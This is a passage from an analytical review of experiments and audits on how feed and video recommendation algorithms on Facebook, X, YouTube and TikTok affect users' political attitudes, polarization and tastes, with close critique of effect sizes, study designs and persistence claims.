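The two treatments also offer a weak test of how attitudes respond to exposure. Before the intervention, people saw about 17 polarizing posts a day. One treatment cut exposure by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day, and the other raised it by 23%, or roughly 4. If every post had the same effect, removing posts should have changed feelings about four times as much as adding them. The estimates were about equal, which might mean that the first few extra posts matter most, or that the added posts were stronger. But the data are also consistent with every post having the same effect, because true effects of 4 degrees and 1 degree would both lie within the confidence intervals.

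It is unclear how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. During the week, people shown fewer polarizing posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale in surveys within the feed. The difference was no longer significant in the final survey, which asked about their emotions over the past week. Feelings about the other party still differed the day after the treatment, but nobody measured them a month later. A drift rule with a fast pull back to baseline would fit these results as well as one with a lasting change.

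### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer version of this kind of experiment. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit and randomly assigned them to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The analysis includes 9,386 people who kept the study's browser extension installed for at least a week.

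| Ranking | What it changed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing traits such as compassion and curiosity | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No significant change |
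| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No significant change |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 SD |

Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD across all five rankings. The estimates for the three other rankings were also negative, and the experiment was too small to show that any ranking was better than another.

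The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.11 points, but Piccardi measured only warmth towards the other party. Part of the narrowing in the newer experiment came from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points. The newer experiment therefore had a smaller effect on this measure than Piccardi's, although it ran longer.

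It may seem odd that this experiment detected 0.027 SD when the formula asks for more than 17,400 people per group. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey. If the researchers had simply compared the treated people with the control group in that survey, they could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.10 SD. They gained precision by surveying people up to three times and fitting the model

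Y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β × D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here Y is person i's answer in survey t, α is that person's usual level, and δ is any change that affected everyone, such as the reaction to the election result. D is 1 if the person's new ranking had started by then and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the new ranking. The last term, ε, is noise. Lasting differences between people, such as lifelong partisanship, don't add to it because α absorbs them.

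Each ranking had about one-seventh of the participants, and the control group had two-sevenths. Pooling the five rankings therefore also made the standard error about a third smaller than comparing just one with the control group. But it makes β an average over five different treatments. If one ranking had lowered polarization by 0.135 SD and the other four had had no effect, the pooled effect would still be 0.027 SD.

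Even with these gains, the result is only just statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05 but apparently not below 0.01. Stray and colleagues also registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would look significant in about 40% of such experiments. Three were significant: polarization, time on the platforms and people's reported experiences, which became slightly worse. Chance alone would rarely produce three, but one of them could easily be a false positive.

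The announcement of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the Meta experiments found no such effect because they tested different algorithms. This is plausible because choosing posts for their content is a more direct way to change feelings than choosing them by date. It is also possible that the results don't conflict. An effect of 0.027 SD is near the limit of what the Facebook experiments could rule out, so chance could explain why one experiment found a significant effect and the others didn't.

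The evidence doesn't support the announcement's further claim that the effects of an algorithmic change are permanent. The experiment lasted six months, but the final survey took place in January, roughly three to four months after most of the new rankings started, while people still had them. The researchers think they measured a settled effect because, in the industry's experience, users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But that experience mostly concerns how people use a platform, and feelings about political parties may settle faster or more slowly. The published estimate also combines the pre-election and January surveys. Separate estimates would help show whether the effect was growing, as a runaway drift rule predicts, or levelling off.

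There are good reasons to think a platform could produce a larger effect. The extension couldn't change people's phone feeds, where most social media use happens. Stray and colleagues also expect that people who become less polarized will share less polarizing material, and that creators will adapt to what the ranking rewards. This argument is the counterpart to the criticism of the Meta experiments, and the extension study didn't test it either.

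People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already been maximising time on the site, replacing it should not have increased that time. The extension recorded only desktop use, so people may have moved some of their time from their phones, and X may have been optimising something else. But many simulations assume that the recommender is very good at maximising engagement, and those that give it perfect knowledge of what keeps people watching may also exaggerate how efficiently a real one would steer them.

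### Political attitudes and tastes for items

These experiments bear most directly on simulations of opinion. Stray and colleagues list agent-based simulations among the reasons to expect that a different ranking could reduce polarization, and their experiment and Piccardi's support the direction of that prediction. The effects were small, however, and none of these studies matches a simulation in which a few weeks of altered recommendations turn moderates into extremists or extremists into moderates. An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found no change in affective polarization, though some political opinions shifted.

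The simulations by Jiang, Curmei, Kalimeris and their colleagues model tastes for items, not feelings about political parties. A person could develop a strong taste for political comedy without disliking the other party any more than before, and survey questions about parties would not reveal a growing taste for chess.

Politics was also a small part of what people saw, making up 6.9% of the Facebook feed for the median American user in 2020. The surveys therefore did not cover most of what a drift rule would act on. And people learn about parties from television, friends and family, which should make their political attitudes more stable than their interest in a hobby they discovered through a feed. A null result for attitudes is therefore only weak evidence against large and rapid drift in tastes.

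Nyhan and colleagues recorded one outcome that is closer to taste, which is how often people engaged with the posts they saw. The treated group saw fewer like-minded posts but became more likely to click on, like, comment on or share each one it saw, whereas the mere-exposure rule predicts that people who see fewer such posts will come to like them less. The group also saw more posts from opposing sources and became slightly less likely to engage with each one.

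The rates could have changed this way without any change in taste, because the treatment also changed which posts people saw. After the demotion, a like-minded post had to score very well on everything else to stay near the top of the feed, so those that remained were probably the most engaging ones. More of the weaker posts from opposing sources would have moved up to fill the gaps. This selection could make the result look like evidence against mere exposure, and perhaps for the opposite rule, in which people tire of what they see too often.

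Showing both groups the same set of posts at the end of the three months would have avoided this problem. Returning everyone to the normal feed would not have been enough, because Facebook's ranking would have learned from three months of different clicks and might have kept showing the groups different posts.

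## Why did turning an algorithm on change users when turning it off did not?

Many people in the Facebook experiments had probably used the ranked feed for years before researchers changed it. If the ranking had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not have reversed the change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared what happens when people start using a feed algorithm with what happens when they stop.

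The researchers could run this experiment because X offered its users two feeds. The chronological feed shows only posts from the accounts a user follows. The algorithmic feed, which is the default, reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 4,965 active users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds. They paid the users to stay on that feed for about seven weeks, then surveyed them again. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

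Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithm. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, about half had to switch it off. Gauthier and colleagues compared each group of switchers with the people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift towards conservative positions.

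| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on significantly affected every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

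### How a follow can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

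Some people then followed the activists they had seen. By the end, people who had switched the algorithm on followed 0.18 SD more conservative activists than those who hadn't. Each new follow also changes the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts. Conservative accounts supplied about 24% of posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, compared with about 15% for those who hadn't.

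Following a few accounts could do this. Suppose someone's chronological feed has 100 posts a day, 15 of them from conservative accounts. If she then follows two conservative activists who each post six times a day, the conservative share of her feed rises from 15% to 24% (27 of 112 posts).

The 60% figure is imprecise. The confidence interval for the rise runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the true increase could be between about 17% and 100%. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they were like the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

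Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls this a "ratchet effect" in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*. She also says that the algorithm promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones, but people who switched it on did not follow more liberal activists. Exposure alone therefore can't explain whom people chose to follow. Zhuravskaya takes the result as an indirect sign that conservative posts were more engaging on X.

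### A change in the account or in the person

The list of accounts a person follows is part of her own account, and it can keep changing what she sees even if she has not lastingly changed. If she opened a new account and followed only the people she had followed before the experiment, she would no longer be following the activists, and any remaining shift in her opinions would be a change in her.

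The drift rules of Jiang, Curmei, Bi and their colleagues describe how the person changes. Their simulated users have no list of followed accounts that could keep supplying the same material after the recommender is turned off.

Suppose that, under the mere-exposure rule, a woman's opinion moves a tenth of the way each week towards the average position of her feed, and the algorithm has shifted both her feed and her opinion to the right. If she turns the algorithm off but her follows keep the feed where it is, her opinion doesn't change. If the feed returns to its old position, about half of the shift in her opinion disappears within seven weeks, since 0.9^7 is 0.48. A modeller who saw only the first case might conclude that the shift never fades and remove the pull back to baseline from the drift rule, even though her opinion stayed the same because her feed did.

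The people who switched off X's algorithm may have been in a similar position. Their feeds contained more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly. Even someone whose opinions closely followed their feed might not have moved left. So we can't tell from the lack of an effect how firmly people held their opinions.

People can also choose to follow someone without their tastes having changed. A user may follow an activist because the algorithm showed her someone she would always have liked. She may also follow people whose posts she doesn't much enjoy. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for them.

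### What the researchers observed and what they inferred

Each participant was assigned one feed for the whole seven weeks, so the researchers never observed anyone switching the algorithm on and then off again. When they surveyed the people whose opinions had shifted, those people were still supposed to be using the algorithm. Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the effects as "shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed".

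There is more direct evidence that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it on, which suggests that they did not unfollow large numbers of activists within seven weeks. But most of these people had long used the algorithm, and nobody recorded which of their follows it had originally prompted. A lasting effect on opinions is a further inference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo calls persistence a hypothesis, though she thinks it is probably the study's most significant contribution.

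That one effect is significant and the other is not does not prove that they differ. Gauthier and colleagues tested the difference in a supplement, and the main estimates allow a rough check. If switching the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, it would have moved the overall index by −0.124 SD. The estimate was +0.017 SD, with a confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. The two effects add up to 0.141 SD instead of zero, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance.

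The finding depends on separating people by their previous feed. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, preregistered the trial as a comparison of people on the algorithmic feed with people on the chronological one, and the public entry doesn't mention separate estimates by previous feed. Among the 24% who started on the chronological feed, those on the algorithm ended up 0.124 SD more conservative than those on the chronological feed. Among the other 76%, they ended up 0.017 SD less conservative. The preregistered comparison combines both groups, so it would have found a difference of only about 0.02 SD, well within the range of chance.

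Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, said in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that they had not expected such a clearly one-directional effect. Splitting the sample was sensible, since switching the algorithm on and switching it off are different treatments. But the result surprised the researchers and came from only a quarter of the participants, so it needs replication more than a predicted result would.

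### People who had chosen the other feed

Random assignment makes switchers comparable with stayers only if they started on the same feed. People who started on the chronological feed had actively rejected the default. They were also slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for hard news than people who started on the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and found that the prediction made no significant difference to the effects. These results make age or education an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out traits the survey didn't measure. The researchers' example is a desire for control, which might lead someone to avoid an algorithm and also to react differently when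 she has to use one.

Many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. Twitter introduced it in 2016, and by 2023 people had to opt out to avoid it. If its effects were permanent, these people would already have shown them when the experiment began, and switching the algorithm on again should have had less effect. Perhaps it still changed them because they had left it quickly the first time, or because the earlier version had influenced them less. The earlier effects may also have worn off, which would count against the idea that the algorithm changes users permanently.

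Comparing all four groups at the end of the experiment gives some further clues.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Following conservative accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
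| Algorithmic, then chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

On both opinions, the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, as expected if using the algorithm has a lasting effect. The data on follows fit this explanation less well. If follows accumulate and rarely disappear, long-standing users of the algorithm should follow at least as many conservative accounts as people who have used it for seven weeks. But the long-standing users scored lower, and their lead over the people who stayed on the chronological feed could be due to chance.

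In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. At a constant rate, 0.12 SD every seven weeks would add up to about 0.9 SD in a year. But the table shows that people who had just started using the algorithm held much the same opinions as existing users, so the effect may level off quickly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups had chosen different feeds and some of the existing users may not have been using the algorithm for long.

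### What switching off can miss

Suppose an algorithm's total effect on an opinion has two parts: R, which disappears when the algorithm is switched off, and P, which persists. An experiment that switches the algorithm on for new users measures R + P. An experiment that switches it off for long-standing users measures only R, because the people who lose the algorithm and the people who keep it both still have P. If the two groups on X were otherwise comparable, R + P was 0.12 SD and R was close to zero, so an experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have missed nearly all of the effect.

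The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram turned the ranking algorithm off for people who had already been using it. Its narrow confidence intervals limit how much of the algorithm's effect could have worn off within three months, but not how much the algorithm had already changed people. The null result could therefore be consistent with a simulation in which tastes drift quickly and then stay where they are.

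This argument doesn't justify dismissing every null result. Switching on X's algorithm did not change affective polarization either, so the X experiment gives no reason to think that the Facebook studies missed a lasting effect on that measure. The followed-accounts explanation also works poorly for Nyhan's experiment, which demoted like-minded posts even from accounts people already followed. If Facebook had polarized those people in a way that Nyhan's experiment couldn't reverse, either the people themselves had changed or the like-minded posts still in their feeds were enough to maintain the effect.

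Leaving a platform removes the accounts a user follows as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. The result fits their explanation, but deactivation also stops everything else people do on Facebook, including arguing with one another.

A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for a random group of users, later turn it off for some of them, and restore the original list of follows for a random half of those. If opinions moved back only among people with restored lists, the changed lists had been maintaining the shift. If opinions stayed shifted in both halves, the people themselves had changed, at least for as long as the researchers kept surveying them. New users would be the best participants, since most others have probably used the algorithm already.

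## Do video recommenders lead viewers to narrower or more extreme material?

Gauthier and colleagues traced the effect of X's algorithm partly to the accounts people chose to follow. On video sites, recommendations play a larger part in what people see. TikTok's algorithm selects almost all the videos in its For You feed. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that recommendations lead to over 70% of viewing on YouTube.

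In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube seemed to recommend increasingly extreme videos, with jogging videos leading to ultramarathons and Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes, in which the recommendations also become more extreme over time. Either could happen to a person's recommendations without changing the person's tastes. No single method measures both how recommendations affect what people watch and how watching affects their tastes.

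| Method | Who picks the videos | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | A program | Where recommendations lead after a given history | Whether anyone would follow them |
| Real users obeying a rule | The researchers | What the system offers to accounts with real histories | What those users would have picked |
| Browsing panels | The users | What people watch over months | What the system offered them |
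| Counterfactual bots | A real user, then a program | How following recommendations differs from the user's own later viewing | How the user's tastes arose |
| Experiments on viewers | The users | Whether different recommendations change viewing or attitudes | Effects slower than the experiment |

### Clicking on whatever comes next

Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers recorded the puppet's homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. To score a video, they looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

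slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 left-wing and 90 right-wing figures would score 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The homepages largely matched the puppets' histories. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the shares fell to 34% and 48%. After following the "up next" videos, very-right puppets got 37% more very-right recommendations than at the start, while very-left puppets had no lasting increase.

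That is fairly good evidence of a filter bubble, at least for these accounts. The evidence of a rabbit hole is weaker. The average slant of very-right videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail, and that of very-left videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic accounted for 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. Even so, 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, because even with a 2% chance at each step, a third of accounts would receive one within twenty steps.

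Few real viewers have a watch history like a sock puppet's, with 100 political videos in a row from one part of the spectrum. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recorded what frequent YouTube users watched in an ordinary week in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. About 4% of the videos came from news channels, and about 11% were other political videos. A recommender might respond quite differently to a history with so little political content.

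Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* (2022) describes an experiment in which 527 people installed a browser extension in autumn 2020 and used their own YouTube accounts. Each person started from a randomly assigned video and, for 20 steps, clicked the recommendation in the same position each time, such as third. Liberals got more liberal recommendations than conservatives did, but the difference was very small and the two sets of recommendations overlapped a great deal.

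Fourteen of the 527, or about 3%, ended up in what the researchers counted as a rabbit hole, where recommendations were both narrow and more partisan than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Three per cent of YouTube's users would be a very large number of people, but the experiment can't show how many of the 14 would have reached the same videos if they had chosen for themselves, or how many would have clicked at all.

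The recommendations also moved somewhat to the right whatever the viewer's politics, and this shift was larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives. The researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm favored conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

These results came too late to test the recommender Tufekci criticized, and the system they describe has since changed. YouTube altered its recommender in 2019 and said the changes cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Outsiders can't rerun the older version to check.

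### What people watched when they chose for themselves

Unlike tests with puppet accounts, browsing panels record the choices of real viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied radical content on YouTube using the browsing records of a large sample of Americans. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) summarize the evidence from such panels in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They report that viewing of radical content did not rise on average over many months or within a session, and that it correlated closely with what the same people read and watched elsewhere. Liu and colleagues add that viewers often reached the videos through links on other sites rather than through YouTube's recommendations.

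If YouTube had been pushing most of its users steadily towards radical videos, average viewing of those videos should have risen. The panel is therefore evidence against large, widespread drift towards them during the months it covered. It is weaker evidence about induced drift, because a flat average could combine a push from the recommender with a natural loss of interest, or a rise among a few people with a fall among many. It also can't show what happened to people who had already been using YouTube for ten years.

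The panel and audit findings are compatible, since an automated account that clicks on every "up next" video will reach videos that a person would have scrolled past. But neither method shows how much of what partisan viewers watch is due to the viewers themselves and how much is due to the recommender.

### Bots that begin as copies of a real viewer

The counterfactual bots of Hosseinmardi and colleagues combine the two. The researchers started with the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, and extracted sequences of 120 YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140. They picked 125 sequences, 32 from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right news. This selection heavily overrepresents far-right viewers, who supplied only about 1% of all the extracted sequences, compared with 66% for the centrists.

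For each sequence, the researchers set up four bots with their own Google accounts. All four watched the person's first 60 videos in order, with pauses and viewing times scaled down from the real ones, so that YouTube had the same information about each. For the next 60 videos, the control bot continued through the person's real viewing history, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top "up next" video in the sidebar, the second picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times per person, since YouTube doesn't always give identical accounts the same recommendations.

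They then subtracted:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Both terms are based on a score given to each channel, where zero is the average. The standard deviation is 0.08, and anything more than 0.16 to the right of zero counts as far right. If a person's later videos averaged 0.15 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.05, the difference of 0.10 would count in the study as the effect of the person's own preference.

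On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person did. The difference was small for centrists. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video in the first half of the sequence, so thirty of them would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The difference did not change much over the 60 steps. A separate run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

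Yu and colleagues found much the same pattern without using bots. Conservative participants were choosing the more partisan videos from their recommendations. In the week before the experiment changed anything, the news and political videos recommended to them had an average slant of 0.25 on the scale from −1 to +1, while the ones they watched averaged 0.56. For very conservative participants, the figures were 0.35 and 0.59.

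So these far-right viewers would probably have watched more moderate videos if they had clicked on recommendations instead of following their own tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues go further and conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences, with recommendations playing "if anything, a moderating role". This broader conclusion is harder to accept, because recommendations had already shaped the replayed histories.

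Suppose YouTube introduced a man to far-right channels in 2017 and he has liked them ever since. All four bots start from his 2022 watch history. The control bot keeps watching far-right videos while the others move towards music and mainstream news, and the whole difference is counted as the effect of his preference. It may be his preference now, but the recommender helped to produce it. The comparison misses that earlier influence, just as switching off X's algorithm can miss a lasting effect on long-standing users.

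Some of the 60 videos the control bot replayed were ones the person had found through recommendations, so the control also does not represent a viewer without a recommender. The study compares a person who used recommendations selectively with a program that only followed them, and does not show what the person would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. Almost any system that mixes in popular videos will also look moderate beside the most partisan 1% of viewers.

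In the same study, people who had just watched a run of two to four far-right videos generally went on to watch more partisan material than bots that had replayed the same run. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpreted such a run as a sign that the person's preferences had moved towards more extreme content. If they are right, the difference reflects real preference drift, but the comparison with bots can't show whether a friend, an election or earlier recommendations caused it.

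### How quickly YouTube's recommendations "forget"

The same researchers measured how long far-right viewing keeps affecting recommendations after it stops. Using 44 far-right viewing histories, they had bots watch either 30 or 120 videos from one person's history and then switch to a centrist's history.

Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the far-right viewing history was. The homepage's average slant was also roughly neutral after 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and their number fell more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

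Someone who watches four or five videos a day would take about a week to watch thirty. That conversion is uncertain because the bots squeezed several months of activity into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to the same videos watched at a normal pace.

This "forgetting time" describes only the recommender, because the bots were scripted to switch to centrist videos. A person whose taste had drifted would probably go on choosing far-right videos, and bots that did so kept getting recommendations almost as partisan as before. A short forgetting time means that the recommender does little to stop viewers who want to move away from far-right videos, which is reassuring only if viewers do want to.

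### How fast feeds adapt, and to what

TikTok's feed adapts to a new interest at a similar speed. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) assigned bots an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator.

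The bots began to get clearly more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both, or roughly half an hour to 70 minutes at half a minute per video. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the gaming bots' videos and food made up 52% of the food bots'. The feeds also narrowed. The more matching videos a bot got, the fewer new hashtags it came across.

The bots with both interests were programmed to treat games and food identically, but in the researchers' model of the feed's long-run behavior, 49% of the videos are about gaming and 18% about food. Someone reading a log of these accounts would see signs of a preference that the bots didn't have, as with the simulated newcomers that Yao and colleagues tested.

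These bots also gave the feed far stronger signals than most people would, since few people rewatch, like and follow everything that interests them. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' TikTok data in which 30% to 50% of the videos were personalized. The measures aren't the same, but the lower figure for real users is consistent with their giving weaker signals.

Results for political and scientific topics vary much more. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. One part of the audit used 32 accounts, eight for each contested topic. Each account first searched for and liked 25 videos on one side of its topic. It then scrolled through the feed for about an hour a day over 15 days, and watched, liked and bookmarked every video that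 agreed with its assigned view, as well as every cooking video.

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

Accounts that had shown the same initial enthusiasm ended up with very different feeds. Political videos arrived within a day and kept coming, while climate and vaccine videos disappeared and were replaced by cooking. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They point out that popularity alone can't explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. They may well be right, but the accounts were also liking every recipe, so part of the "neutralizing" effect could be ordinary personalization towards the one subject TikTok had plenty of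 videos about.

For US politics, the accounts mostly got videos from their own side from the beginning, and this hardly changed over the two weeks. Four further accounts liked videos from both sides equally. The left-leaning share of their political videos grew from about 85% to about 90%, whereas earlier audits around the 2024 election had found that TikTok favored right-leaning videos. Four accounts are very few, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States during their audit may explain the result.

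In a recent audit of YouTube, the change in harmful recommendations varied with the viewing history an account started with. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026), sock puppets began with histories in which none, a quarter or half of the videos were violent, sexual or hateful. They then went through 30 rounds of recommendations, picking videos by their position in the list. On the homepage, the share of harmful recommendations rose by 2.5 percentage points for puppets with clean histories and by 0.6 points for those whose histories were a quarter harmful. It fell by 1.7 points for those whose histories were half harmful.

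Testing only clean accounts would have suggested that YouTube leads users down a rabbit hole, and testing only the worst accounts that it moderates them. Both results occur because the puppet picks videos by position, regardless of content, so each round dilutes its original history with the videos YouTube typically recommends, and the three groups move towards one another. Li and colleagues also ran versions in which they moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list before the puppet picked. This changed what the puppet clicked on, and for the middle group it turned the rise of 0.6 points into a fall of 0.9.

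### When the method decides the answer

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) examines how much an audit's findings depend on its design. The researchers trained sock puppets on 32 videos, either popular ones or fringe ones about subjects such as the flat earth. Each puppet then opened a "seed" video, also popular or fringe, and followed recommendations for ten steps. To see how much of any difference between designs was due to chance, the researchers ran matching crawls simultaneously and also compared repeats of the same design.

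The seed video affected recommendations more than the training videos did. Swapping a fringe seed for a popular one changed the average views of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million beyond the variation between identical crawls, while swapping all 32 training videos changed the average by 0.8 to 1.8 million. A single recent video could outweigh the whole training history, which fits the short memory that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in YouTube's sidebar.

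The number of recommendations the puppet followed mattered even more. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million by the tenth. The variety of channels, measured as entropy, fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, which is like going from 24 equally common channels to 9. An auditor who followed ten recommendations instead of one with the same puppet would therefore find a narrower and more obscure selection, and might well attribute the difference to the puppet's politics rather than to the number of clicks.

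Other choices made no significant difference, including whether the puppet had a real account or only browser cookies, and whether it watched 10% of each video or all of it. This supports the method of Haroon and colleagues, who used cookies and 30-second views. The evidence is fairly strong for cookies but weaker for viewing time, because each viewing-time comparison used only eight crawls. The confidence interval for the difference between watching 50% and 25% of each video runs from −3.5 to 1.5 million views, so the effect could be as large as that of the seed.

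Auditors also differ in how they score videos. Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos by who had shared them on Twitter, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video on a channel the same score. If a channel posts both football highlights and political rants, the first method can score them differently, but the second cannot.

TikTok audits have similar problems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that their results reproduced poorly and were valid only for a short time. Most audits have also used TikTok's website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which presents a method for auditing the mobile app. An audit may be accurate only for the place and week in which it was run. Calibrating the recommender in a simulation would require several audits, spread over time and run with more than one kind of account.

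### What slanted recommendations do to people

Liu and colleagues ran experiments with people on a site they built to look like YouTube. The site showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations for those videos. Participants watched a first video, chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the other half, two took the same side and two took the opposite side. The researchers surveyed everyone about a week before the viewing session and again immediately after it. These three experiments and a fourth, on rabbit holes, had 8,883 participants in total.

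The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. The slanted recommendations also had large effects on how long moderates stayed. Moderates who began with a liberal video on the minimum wage stayed 7 minutes longer in one of the studies, while those who began with a conservative video on guns left 5 minutes earlier.

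The recommendations barely changed viewers' attitudes. The researchers scored opinions on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no significant effect on opinions, and the researchers found no sign of greater hostility between parties. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 points in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points. The abstract's "no detectable polarizing effects" is a fair summary overall but slightly too strong for that study.

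The null result is less surprising given how small the difference in viewing was. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and a half of one video. The experiment is a good test of what a more slanted recommender does in a single sitting, but it provides only weak evidence about the effects of watching a lot of slanted video.

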